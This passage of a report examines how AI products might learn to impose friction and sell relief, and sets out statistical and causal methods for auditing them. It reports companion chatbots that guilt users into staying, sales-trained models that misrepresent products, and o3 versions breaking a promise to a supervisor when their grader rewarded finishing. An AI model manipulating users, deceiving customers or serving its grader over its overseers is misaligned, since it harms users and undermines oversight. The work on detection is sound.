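| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Begs the user not to go | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, while anger led people to send messages objecting to the other replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed, and three quarters of those who kept writing repeated that they wanted to leave.

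The hint kept people longest and did not measurably increase their intention to abandon the app. An optimizer scored on time in the app would tend to find this kind of friction, because it increases that time now with little apparent loss of later revenue. But intentions stated after reading one exchange are weak evidence of what users do after months of such hints.

These replies make it harder to leave, as Amazon's cancellation pages do, and the companies earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertisements when people stay. But the apps did not offer to sell an easier exit. De Freitas and colleagues leave open where the behaviour came from. A developer may have asked for it in the chatbot's instructions, training on engagement may have produced it, or the models may have learned it from human writing about people who hate goodbyes.

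### Rewarding a model for sales

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, rewarded language models for selling. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote pitches for electronics from real product descriptions. Simulated customers with 20 personalities chose between pairs of pitches, and El and Zou trained each model on the winning pitches. In a second version of the training, the models also learned to predict the customers' comments.

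Simulated customers preferred the pitches Llama wrote after training to its earlier ones about 56% of the time, and real people did so at a similar rate, in 520 of 925 comparisons. With the second training method, the share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more in every thousand. This is the 14% increase in deceptive marketing that the paper's summary links to a 6.3% increase in sales. But the sales figure comes from the other method, which increased misrepresentation by only 5.7%.

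Qwen's misrepresentation rose more in relative terms, from 0.91% to as much as 1.43%, although its sales hardly improved. This does not fit well with the idea that selling more required more deception. The results suggest that training on sales can make a model slightly less honest, at least on this task. The experiment could not show whether models learn to create friction, because they controlled only the wording of one pitch and could not make anything worse for the customer beforehand.

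### Whether a model follows its grader

In all these experiments, the training rewarded the behaviour the model then displayed. A model might also learn, more generally, to work out what its *grader*, the process that scores its answers, will reward. This is hard to detect because a model that follows the grader behaves like one that follows the user whenever the grader rewards what the user wants.

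In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model was following its grader. They trained one copy of the model on thousands of fake articles, memos and other documents in which the grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. They trained another copy on documents with the roles reversed. If the copies' behavior differed in the direction of what the grader supposedly rewarded, the model was following the grader.

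They applied this to early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then complete the task only by using that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
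|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, which involved falsifying reports, showed a similar change. Højmark and colleagues also examined models that another research group had trained to cheat on programming tests. On a question of coding style, the average difference in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the difference rose only from 2 to 15.

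The evidence for the increase during ordinary training comes from a single run, and most of the tasks were short programming exercises. Training on fake documents may also change a model in unintended ways. The tasks involved no customers or prices, so they resemble friction-then-sell less than the companion apps do. But the findings raise the possibility of another route to the strategy. A model that follows its grader, and has learned that the grader rewards revenue, might make a product worse even if nobody had trained it on sales. No experiment has tested this.

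### What an AI product would need to learn the strategy

To learn to impose friction and sell relief, an optimizer must control some of the friction, get feedback on the purchases that follow, and try different amounts of friction so that it can compare the results. It needs memory of the user only for some kinds of targeting. It can make a service worse for everybody without that memory, and the experiments with susceptible users indicate that clues in the current conversation can be enough to target them.

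The optimizer could be simpler software that sets limits, times offers or decides which model answers a question, rather than the language model itself. A benchmark that examines only the model's replies would then miss friction created elsewhere in the product.

| Product | Friction and relief | What the optimizer would have to control | Feedback from sales | Possible knowledge of the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
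| Assistant with message limits | Running out of messages; a higher limit or credits | The limit, or how many messages a task takes | Upgrades after users reach the limit | Past chats and past upgrades |
| Coding agent that charges by the token | Unfinished or faulty code; more paid work | How thoroughly it works | Spending on each project | The code and earlier spending |
| Learning app | Hard exercises and lost energy; hints or refills | Which exercise comes next | Purchases within seconds | A record of every answer |
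| Assistant with advertising | Advertisements or weaker answers; a better plan | How many advertisements appear, or which model answers | Upgrades and advertising revenue | Past chats and saved preferences |

Message limits are usually posted rules that people set, and a fixed limit does not adapt. The model can still affect how fast users reach it. If Composer's unnecessary questions had appeared in a product with a daily limit, each reply to them might have used up a message. A model rewarded for upgrades could learn to ask more such questions, but it would get useful feedback only if the company linked an upgrade to the conversations before it, possibly days earlier.

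A coding agent's incentive depends on the price plan. Many companies charge for tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads and writes. An agent that leaves a fault in the code and charges for the tokens used to repair it would be like the vacuum cleaner that spills dirt, if the customer paid for each cleaning. Under a flat monthly fee, extra tokens cost the company money, so an optimizer scored on profit would be more likely to learn to do too little. Composer's published results suggest a safer objective. Jackson and colleagues report how often edits remain in the user's code and how often users send dissatisfied replies, and both measures would get worse if the agent left faults to repair later.

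Learning apps probably come closest to meeting all the conditions. Some give users a limited supply of "energy" or "hearts" that runs down as they practise or make mistakes, and sell refills or unlimited use. An optimizer that chose the exercises could make the supply run out sooner by choosing harder ones. It would receive data on any resulting purchase almost immediately, and it would already have a detailed record of what each student finds difficult. The company would still have to reward the optimizer for purchases rather than for learning.

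Advertising is a different way for companies to earn money from an assistant's answers. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, and they reportedly reached about $100 million in annualized revenue within six weeks, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). The paper also describes an earlier study in which most of 23 models, when gently steered towards a sponsored flight, recommended it even though it cost about twice as much. In the paper's own tests, the most effective addition to the user's prompt reduced such recommendations by a factor of about 47 in ten open models and eliminated them in two OpenAI models.

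Those models followed instructions to favour a sponsor, so they didn't learn the behaviour from sales. Nor is a sponsored recommendation an obstacle. The closer danger is an assistant that sells an upgrade and can choose between a stronger and a weaker model for each question. If an optimizer made that choice and its score counted upgrade sales, it might learn to give a weak answer when the user was most likely to pay for a better one.

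Neither Meta nor Cursor describes rewarding its model for purchases. Other companies may train on sales without disclosing it, but having the incentive and the technical means is not evidence that they do.

### Scarce computing capacity and invented scarcity

A usage limit on an AI product may have an honest reason that a waiting timer in a puzzle game lacks. Every answer uses expensive chips and electricity. When all the chips are busy, one more free message delays another user's, so the company has to ration messages. Even at quiet times, the company may have another use for the chips, such as training new models.

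A company that lowers its free limit can both save money and earn more by selling relief from the limit. Suppose each message costs the company half a cent to answer, and it lowers the limit from 20 messages a day to 15. It then saves 75 cents a month on each user who would have sent all 20 every day. If the lower limit also leads one in a hundred of these users to subscribe that month, and a subscription brings in $10 after the cost of serving the subscriber, the company gains another 10 cents per user on average. In this invented example, most of the gain comes from the saving.

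If the cost of a message later falls to a twentieth of a cent, the saving drops to 7.5 cents, while the gain from subscriptions is still at least 10 cents. The same limit now earns the company more through subscriptions than it saves on computing. If the company keeps it for that reason, a limit that began as rationing has become a friction-then-sell strategy. An optimizer scored on profit would use only the sum of the two amounts, so the company might not know which one was keeping the limit in place.

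Differences between users are easier to interpret. A shortage of chips can explain why everyone gets fewer messages on a busy afternoon, and high costs can explain a lower limit for people who send very long documents. But if two people use the service at the same times and in the same way, and differ only in how likely they seem to pay, neither reason explains why one gets a lower limit.

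## How an audit could detect a learned strategy

An audit of a suspected product has to establish that friction rose, that it rose because relief was for sale, and that it rose most for people who were likely to pay. A friction-then-sell strategy does not require such targeting, but a system with data on each user would probably learn it, and a company would find targeted friction harder to explain away.

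Auditors could start from existing frameworks for recommender systems. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) proposes that auditors study the product, write scenarios of possible harm, choose measurements, and report in enough detail for others to repeat the work. Each scenario specifies who is harmed, how, and by which part of the product. For the puzzle game, a scenario might be that players who have bought moves before get harder boards and spend more as a result.

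Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* that a causal measurement needs an intervention, an outcome and a metric. In the puzzle game, the auditor could intervene by making an account look like a paying customer's. The outcome would be whether a standard computer player fails the boards the account receives, and the metric would be the difference in failure rates between accounts.

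What an auditor can establish depends on access.

| Method | Access needed | Friction rose? | Because relief was for sale? | Aimed at likely payers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired accounts | None | Only compared with the other account | No | Yes |
| Records donated by users | None | Yes, if they go back far enough | No | Partly |
| Timing of friction around offers | None | Yes | Suggestive | Partly |
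| Random holdout group | Company's cooperation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sale-off comparison | Company's cooperation | Yes | Yes | Yes, if broken down by user |
| Retraining without revenue | Full | Yes | Yes, if the training is realistic | Yes |
| Causal diagram | Full | No | Only whether an incentive is possible | No |

### Paired accounts

An outsider can open accounts that behave identically and differ only in how willing they seem to be to pay. Researchers call these fake accounts sock puppets. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising on TikTok, describes them as one of the two main tools for testing platforms from outside, along with recruiting real users.

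Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, used the method on the social network X in November 2024. They created 14 personas with different ages, backgrounds and politics, and opened 80 accounts for each. A language model decided what each account liked or followed, using the same instructions for all 80. Twenty accounts kept the persona's true profile, and three other sets of 20 appeared to have a different age, gender or location. If π is the fixed way of behaving, *s* the signal that the platform sees, and *Y* the outcome, the quantity of interest is

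Δ = E[*Y* | *s*₁, π] − E[*Y* | *s*₀, π].

The signals had almost no measurable effect on what X showed when averaged over all personas. But within single personas, about twice as many effects were significant as chance would produce, and they went in different directions. An average could similarly hide a strategy of creating obstacles and selling their removal, if the software made boards harder for committed players and easier for those about to leave.

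In the puzzle game, the same program would play both accounts in a pair. On one account, it would buy a $4 pack of coins on the first day and never spend them. Since the program plays equally well on both accounts and uses no help on either, a consistent difference in their boards must be a response to the purchase or to something that came with it. As with Ryanair's seats, a significant result is evidence only against the hypothesis tested, which here is that boards do not depend on past purchases.

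An audit could produce a false positive if the company gives paying customers a different version of the game, or makes their boards harder because it thinks they enjoy a challenge. Chance could also produce one. *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2014) describes an experiment in which removing dating from an account's listed interests changed the advertisements shown to it. When the researchers repeated the experiment two months later with different dating websites, they found no significant effect. An auditor should therefore confirm any finding on fresh accounts before publishing it.

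The most likely cause of a false negative is that test accounts do not behave like customers. An optimizer that learns from each player's reactions will soon stop making boards harder for an account that never buys after a near miss. The auditor could instead run two groups of accounts that spend the same amount, one buying moves right after near misses and the other at random times. If only the near-miss buyers start getting harder boards, the software has probably learned which players respond to failure by buying.

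An auditor who does not know what triggers the friction could use a program to search for the trigger. In *AutoLike*, Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025) trained a reinforcement learning agent to steer TikTok's recommendations by liking or skipping videos. The agent got TikTok to show twice as much negative content about mental health as in a control run. The auditor could reward a similar agent for receiving hard boards. The search might only show that good players get harder boards, so the auditor would then still need a controlled comparison.

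Companies also suspend fake accounts. Morosini and colleagues made theirs pause between actions as people do and connect from IP addresses that matched their supposed locations. If the game suspends more of the paying accounts than the others, the remaining accounts in the two groups are no longer comparable, so an auditor should report how many accounts were suspended in each group.

### How many rounds the test needs

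Suppose the standard computer player fails 60% of the boards that ordinary accounts receive, and the auditor wants to be able to detect a rate of 63% for accounts that look like payers. Auditors commonly accept a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists, and want an 80% chance of finding a real one, which statisticians call 80% *power*. If every round is independent, the number of rounds needed in each group is

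*n* = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The numbers 1.96 and 0.842 correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With *p*₁ = 0.60 and *p*₂ = 0.63, *n* is about 4,130.

But rounds from the same account are not independent. The game may have given that account an easy setting for the week, so its thirtieth round adds less information than a round from a new account. If each account plays *m* rounds and the correlation between rounds on the same account is ρ, the auditor has to multiply *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With 30 rounds per account and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 2.45, so each group needs about 10,100 rounds, or 340 accounts.

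| Failure rates to tell apart | Rounds per group if independent | Rounds per group with correlation | Accounts per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 61% | 37,500 | 91,900 | 3,060 |
| 60% and 63% | 4,130 | 10,100 | 340 |
| 60% and 65% | 1,470 | 3,600 | 120 |
| 60% and 70% | 350 | 870 | 29 |

Auditing for a three-point difference is affordable, since coins for 340 paying accounts would cost about $1,360. At two minutes a round, the two groups would play for about 670 hours in total, which programs can do in parallel. Playing more rounds per account only slightly reduces the number of accounts needed. With 100 rounds each, the auditor still needs about 250 accounts per group, and more rounds can't reduce that below about 206.

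Targeting makes a learned strategy harder to detect. If the game raises the failure rate by three points for only a fifth of the personas, the average rises by 0.6 points, and detecting that takes about 25 times as many accounts as detecting a three-point rise. Testing each persona separately avoids this averaging but creates more chances for a false positive. With 14 personas and a 5% threshold for each, an honest game has about a 51% chance of producing at least one significant difference. Dividing the threshold by 14 corrects for this but requires about 80% more accounts for each persona.

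A system that changes during the audit causes a similar problem. If the company switches the targeting off halfway through, the average difference falls to 1.5 points and the test needs four times as many rounds. The auditor should run both groups at the same time, so that an update affects both, and record the game's version for every round.

Even a well-run test will sometimes flag an honest game. Suppose auditors test 100 games, of which 10 make boards three points harder for payers. They should catch about eight of those 10. Among the 90 honest games, about four or five would show a statistically significant difference by chance, and in about two of these the boards would appear harder for payers. Roughly one accusation in five would then be false, which is another reason to repeat the test on new accounts.

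### Records from real players

Game histories donated by real players avoid the problem of unrealistic behaviour, but they are easy to misread. Suppose a game chooses hard and normal boards at random, half of each, and players buy moves after 6% of hard boards and 2% of normal ones. Three quarters of purchases will follow a hard board, even though the software hasn't adapted to anyone. Players who have bought moves will also have had more hard boards than average, because hard boards make a purchase more likely.

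An auditor should compare the boards players received after their first purchase with those that similar players who had bought nothing received on the same levels. The results could still be wrong, since volunteers may join because they feel cheated, and payers may differ from other players in unrecorded ways. An audit could also miss the strategy if too few heavy spenders take part.

The timing of friction gives a further clue, as in the hypothetical tutoring app, where exercises became harder just before each offer of a paid hint. But many games offer help because a player is stuck, which can produce the same pattern. If an offer appears after three straight losses, the failure rate over those rounds is 100% by definition. For a player who always loses 60% of rounds, the rate will seem to drop to 60% right after the offer, and a player who paid might conclude that the game had rewarded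 them.

Offers that do not depend on how someone is playing provide a fairer test. If the company announces a weekend sale on extra moves, the auditor can check whether boards become harder when the sale starts and easier when it ends. New levels released for the same weekend could cause a false positive, so the auditor should compare the same levels before and during the sale. The test will miss a strategy that operates all the time.

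People can also combine the two outside methods. In *Why am I seeing this*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) built a tool that lets ordinary users test their suspicions about advertising with invented personas that differ mainly in one attribute. A player who suspected that late-night spending led to harder boards could check with a similar tool.

### Holdout groups and the sale-off comparison

If the company cooperates, the auditor no longer has to imitate customers. The company can assign a random group of real players to a *holdout*, where a fixed rule chooses the boards instead of the optimizer. Comparing this group with the other players shows how the optimizer affects difficulty, spending and how many players quit, and which players it affects. It does not show why the optimizer makes boards harder, since harder boards might also keep players interested.

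The sale-off comparison tests whether the optimizer serves hard boards because they lead players to buy extra moves. The company stops selling extra moves to a random group of players while the optimizer continues to learn. This group needs its own copy of the optimizer. A single model that learns mostly from players who can buy moves might keep serving the hard boards to everyone, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that sales made no difference. Each copy should start untrained and learn from the same number of players.

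The auditor should again measure difficulty by having a standard computer player attempt the boards. Real players who can buy help may win more often on the same boards, so their win rates would hide the added difficulty.

An optimizer scored only on playing time might also choose harder boards when moves are on sale, because stuck players can buy more moves and are less likely to quit. To avoid this false positive, the audit needs another group that gets extra moves for free. These invented failure rates illustrate how that group separates the two explanations.

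| What the optimizer is scored on | Moves on sale | Moves free | No extra moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 63% | 60% | 60% |
| Playing time | 63% | 64% | 60% |

Comparing only the groups with and without sales gives a difference of three points in both rows. The free moves show that the revenue optimizer makes boards harder only when someone might pay. For a queue that sells priority, the auditor would compare the average wait across all customers.

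Players in different groups may also affect one another. In a competitive game, people who cannot buy packs would still face opponents who can, so the company might have to randomize whole leagues or regions. An optimizer that can no longer profit from hard boards may also shift the friction elsewhere, such as to longer timers or to gates like those in the field experiment. An auditor can check for this by measuring the total time a standard player needs to reach level 60 without paying, as well as the difficulty of each board.

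Data from the internet radio service Pandora can help auditors decide how long such a test should run. Pandora's free service interrupts the music with advertisements, which listeners can avoid by paying for a subscription. In one experiment, described in an abstract from the Toulouse School of Economics (2019), Pandora assigned almost 35 million listeners to nine groups that heard different numbers of advertisements for 21 months. Listeners were three times as sensitive to advertising as a one-month test would have suggested.

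In *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, Goli, Reiley and Zhang (2025) report another experiment, which varied the number of ads per hour for more than seven million people over 18 months. The effect on subscriptions leveled off in less than six months, but the effect on listening took more than a year. A six-month test would therefore measure nearly all the subscriptions gained by showing more ads, but only some of the listening lost.

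These experiments show that a company can randomize friction for millions of people over a long period. They were not sale-off comparisons, because they varied the friction but not the sale of relief. An earlier version of the study, *Personalized Versioning* (2020), estimated that moving advertisements from some listeners to others could raise subscription profits by 10% without reducing total advertising profits. An auditor who looked only at the average number of advertisements could easily miss such a change.

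Withholding extra moves from 1% of players for the comparison should cost the company roughly 1% of its revenue from extra moves, and less if some of those players stay longer. The method also avoids most disputes about trade secrets, because the auditor can assign players to groups at random and receive records of the boards and purchases without seeing how the optimizer works.

### When the company recognizes the test

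A company that knows which accounts or questions belong to an audit can treat them differently. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, cite a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public ad library. According to the report, Meta tracked the searches that Japanese regulators used to look for scams, ran the same searches and deleted what the regulators would find. This made the library look cleaner without a general effort to screen out scams.

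Godinot and colleagues calculate the minimum number of answers a company has to falsify to pass an audit. The auditor asks a system for yes-or-no decisions about people in two groups. If the true gap between the groups is *d*, the auditor tolerates a gap of ε, and the smaller group has *n* people, the company has to change at least (|*d*| − ε)*n* answers.

The same formula applies if an auditor describes 200 likely payers and 200 other players and asks whether each would get a hard board. Six false answers out of 400 could be enough to hide a gap three percentage points above the tolerated level.

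The auditor can include canaries, which are questions whose true answers it already knows, perhaps from its own test accounts. If the company cannot recognize them, the chance of catching at least one false answer is 1 − (1 − *m*/*N*)ᵏ, where *m* is the number of false answers, *N* the total and *k* the number of canaries. With six false answers out of 400, the auditor has a 26% chance of catching at least one using 20 canaries, and a 78% chance using 100. The puzzle game's boards are partly random, so its canaries would need a record of the random number behind each board. Otherwise an honest company might appear to be lying.

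Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the whole audit. The company has to answer questions about many more people than the auditor will check, and commit to its answers. The auditor then reads some of the answers, using a cryptographic technique that keeps the company from learning which ones. To be sure of hiding the gap, the company must falsify many more answers, which makes detection more likely. The protocol does not prove that the system answering the auditor is the one that serves customers, so canaries from live accounts remain useful.

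### Reading the objective and the inputs

With full access, an auditor can read what the optimizer is built to increase and what data it has on each player, but the code alone may not show whether it has learned the strategy. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined about 615,000 lines of code that X has published from the system behind its timeline. They started from what users see and traced each decision back to the software and data that produce it. At 13 points they could trace no further, because the running code depends on a model, list or setting that X has not released.

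X's software predicts how likely a user is to like, reply to or otherwise engage with a post, then adds up the predictions using a weight for each. All 30 weights are zero in the published code, and X sets the real values elsewhere. A reader can therefore see which reactions the system predicts but not which ones it rewards. A puzzle game's objective might similarly read

score = *a* × minutes played + *b* × dollars spent + *c* × player rating.

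Without the value of *b*, an auditor cannot tell whether revenue matters a great deal or not at all.

Reading code can also produce false accusations. X's code from 2023 multiplied the scores of paying "Blue" users' posts by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. These boosts no longer operate, but some of the old code is still in the release. Bekavac and Mayer counted 36 settings in abandoned code that they would have mistaken for dead ends in the live system if they had not checked which code the current system uses.

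The more serious danger is that an auditor will miss a strategy because the objective looks harmless. A company may have commercial reasons for choosing a target that doesn't measure money, as Playtika could have had for its completion rate, or for keeping one version of an optimizer over another. An auditor therefore needs the records of how the company chose its targets and versions, as well as the objective's formula.

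An auditor who looks only at a model's inputs can wrongly infer targeting or miss it. A model that uses purchase history might do so only to avoid offering people things they already own. A model without that history can still target people, because other data may reveal the same thing. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a university that predicts applicants' grades without using their race. If race affects which high school people attend, a model that uses the school can still respond to race. In a game, the price of someone's phone or the time of day they play could indicate their willingness to pay.

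A legal right to inspect a system does not ensure that anyone tests how it behaves. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) examines the first independent audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok under the EU's Digital Services Act. The auditors followed a standard based on financial auditing, which relies largely on inspecting documents, interviewing staff and checking controls at a particular moment.

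TikTok's auditors said they could not get enough evidence about all the changes to its recommender systems to judge whether users' settings had worked throughout the year. They gave TikTok negative conclusions where they admitted such limits, while YouTube's auditors gave positive conclusions without publishing statistics to support their claims. Solarova and colleagues recommend adding tests with simulated users. Such tests seem essential for detecting a learned strategy, since staff cannot describe it in an interview if they do not know about it.

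### Retraining without the revenue term

An auditor who can run the company's training software can remove revenue from the objective and see what changes. In the formula above, this means setting *b* to zero. The auditor trains one copy of the optimizer with the original objective and another without revenue, using the same data and settings, then asks both to choose boards for the same players. These invented results show the pattern to look for:

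| Share of hard boards | Likely payers | Other players |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with revenue | 40% | 22% |
| Trained without revenue | 20% | 21% |
| Difference | 20 points | 1 point |

If the revenue term doubled the share of hard boards for likely payers and barely changed it for anyone else, that would be strong evidence that the system makes boards hard to raise revenue and that it targets likely payers. But copies trained the same way also differ somewhat by chance, so the auditor should train several with the revenue term and several without it. If copies with the same objective varied by 15 points, a 20-point gap between the two groups would be much weaker evidence.

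Both copies must be trained from scratch, because an optimizer that has already learned to serve hard boards may keep serving them. The audit can also miss the strategy if other parts of the objective are proxies for revenue. For example, an optimizer scored on visits to the game's shop could learn to frustrate players even if sales aren't part of its score. The auditor can then remove these proxies one by one.

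A difference between the copies can also have an innocent explanation. Players might spend more on elaborate boards because boosters are more fun to use there, and those boards might happen to be harder. Optimizing for revenue would then make the boards harder, even though frustration was not what led players to spend.

The data may be unsuitable too. If the old optimizer almost never gave likely payers a normal board, its records contain little information about what they would have done with one. The auditor could simulate their behavior instead, but the results would depend on the simulation's assumptions about players. A more reliable option is to train both copies on small random groups of real players. This takes longer and exposes some players to the suspected harm, so the auditor should set a limit on difficulty beforehand.

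### Tracing the effect through frustration

To find out whether the optimizer gains from frustration in particular, an auditor can draw a *causal influence diagram*. It shows the optimizer's decision, the things that the decision affects, and the score, connected by arrows from causes to effects. For the puzzle game, it might contain these paths:

- board → frustration → purchase of moves → revenue
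- board → frustration → player leaves → revenue
- board → enjoyment → player stays → revenue

Everitt and colleagues define an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable, which exists, roughly, if the optimizer's score depends on its influence over that variable. They prove that a diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through the variable to the score. The puzzle game's diagram therefore allows an incentive to control frustration.

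This is a useful way to screen a design before anybody has played the game, but it would flag nearly every game that sells help. The theorem shows only whether an incentive is possible, not how strong it is compared with the cost of losing players. The method can also miss an incentive if the auditor leaves an arrow out of the diagram. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires already knowing the causal relationships.

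They also show how to remove an incentive. In their example, a system that recommends posts can get more clicks by changing users' opinions. Its designers could instead reward it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from users' original opinions, so that changing those opinions would not increase its reward. Similarly, a games company could score its optimizer on the purchases a model predicts the player would make after a normal board. The prediction would have to exclude the effect of earlier hard boards, or the incentive would return.

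In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) develop this into a general method. They call something "delicate" if a good reward for it is hard to specify and manipulating it can easily do harm. The system's score then counts only the effects of an action that do not pass through the delicate part. To calculate this score, the designer sets the delicate part to the value it would have had under some default action.

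They illustrate the method with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river because the short path earns 10 points and the long way earns 1. The path-specific agent scores each action as if the person would stay on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, it uses the short path.

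In a simulated recommender system, the method reduced how far users' preferences drifted, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. But some drift remained, because users became more interested in whatever they saw, even when the system chose at random.

A game could have the same problem. Suppose a hard board raises the chance of a $4 purchase by three percentage points, which adds 12 cents in expected revenue, but loses 8 cents because some players leave. An ordinary revenue optimizer would serve the board for the net gain of 4 cents. Now suppose frustration accounts for two of the three points and 7 of the 8 cents lost. With frustration held at its normal level, the calculated gain is 4 cents and the loss is 1 cent, so the optimizer would still serve the board for a net gain of 3 cents.

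If frustration had accounted for all three points, the optimizer would have counted only the 1-cent loss and left the board unchanged. Ignoring frustration removes the incentive to cause it but also the main incentive to avoid it, so a company that used this method would still need a limit on difficulty.

An auditor might want to estimate how much of the extra revenue comes from players' frustration, which accounts for two thirds of the purchases in this example. The company could randomize the boards, ask some players how frustrated they feel, and see who buys. The estimate could be too high if people who are easily frustrated also tend to spend more for other reasons, and asking the question may change what players do. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone cannot identify path-specific effects beyond a single step, so an auditor studying many rounds would need a simulation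 or further assumptions.

### Records that the law could require

Most of these tests depend on information that a company can easily discard. Bekavac and Mayer recommend that platforms disclose the settings actually in use, keep published code in step with the running system, and mark which parts of the code are live. For a product that adjusts friction and sells relief, a regulator could require a company to keep:

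- the optimizer's objective, with every weight and target, and the dates on which they changed
- the data it receives about each user and the kinds of friction it can adjust
- the friction each user met, the offers they saw and what they bought
- the probability with which the system chose each level of friction
- the results of every experiment, including versions the company rejected
- saved copies of the optimizer from different dates
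- results from a small, permanent holdout group

The probabilities would let an investigator estimate what would have happened under another policy. If the system gave a certain kind of player a hard board 90% of the time and a normal one 10% of the time, the investigator can weight each normal board nine times as heavily as each hard one, so that the two kinds count equally overall, as if the company had chosen between them by coin toss. This method fails if the system never gave such players a normal board, so a rule might also require a little random variation.

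Saved copies of the system would help show whether it learned the strategy. An investigator could test copies from January and June on the same players. Suppose the June copy gave paying players harder boards than everyone else, and the January copy did not. If nobody had changed the code or the objective in between, the difference must have come from training.

Companies would have to keep the records for several years, longer than Nexon kept some of its MapleStory logs. But detailed histories of when people fail and spend money are sensitive, and could help a company target vulnerable players. A regulator could require companies to replace names with codes, store old records separately and open them only for an investigation.

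A company might object that disclosing its objective would help competitors or let players exploit the game. Both concerns justify restricting who sees the records, but not discarding them. Under the Digital Services Act, regulators can already demand explanations of how the largest platforms' recommender systems work, and approved researchers can apply for unpublished data. A similar arrangement for games would let an auditor publish the difference in failure rates without revealing the weights.

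False records are harder to prevent because outsiders cannot easily confirm that a company runs the code it discloses. An auditor can partly check the records by saving every board that 340 test accounts receive and comparing those boards with the company's log. This works only if the company did not know which accounts were tests when it wrote the log.
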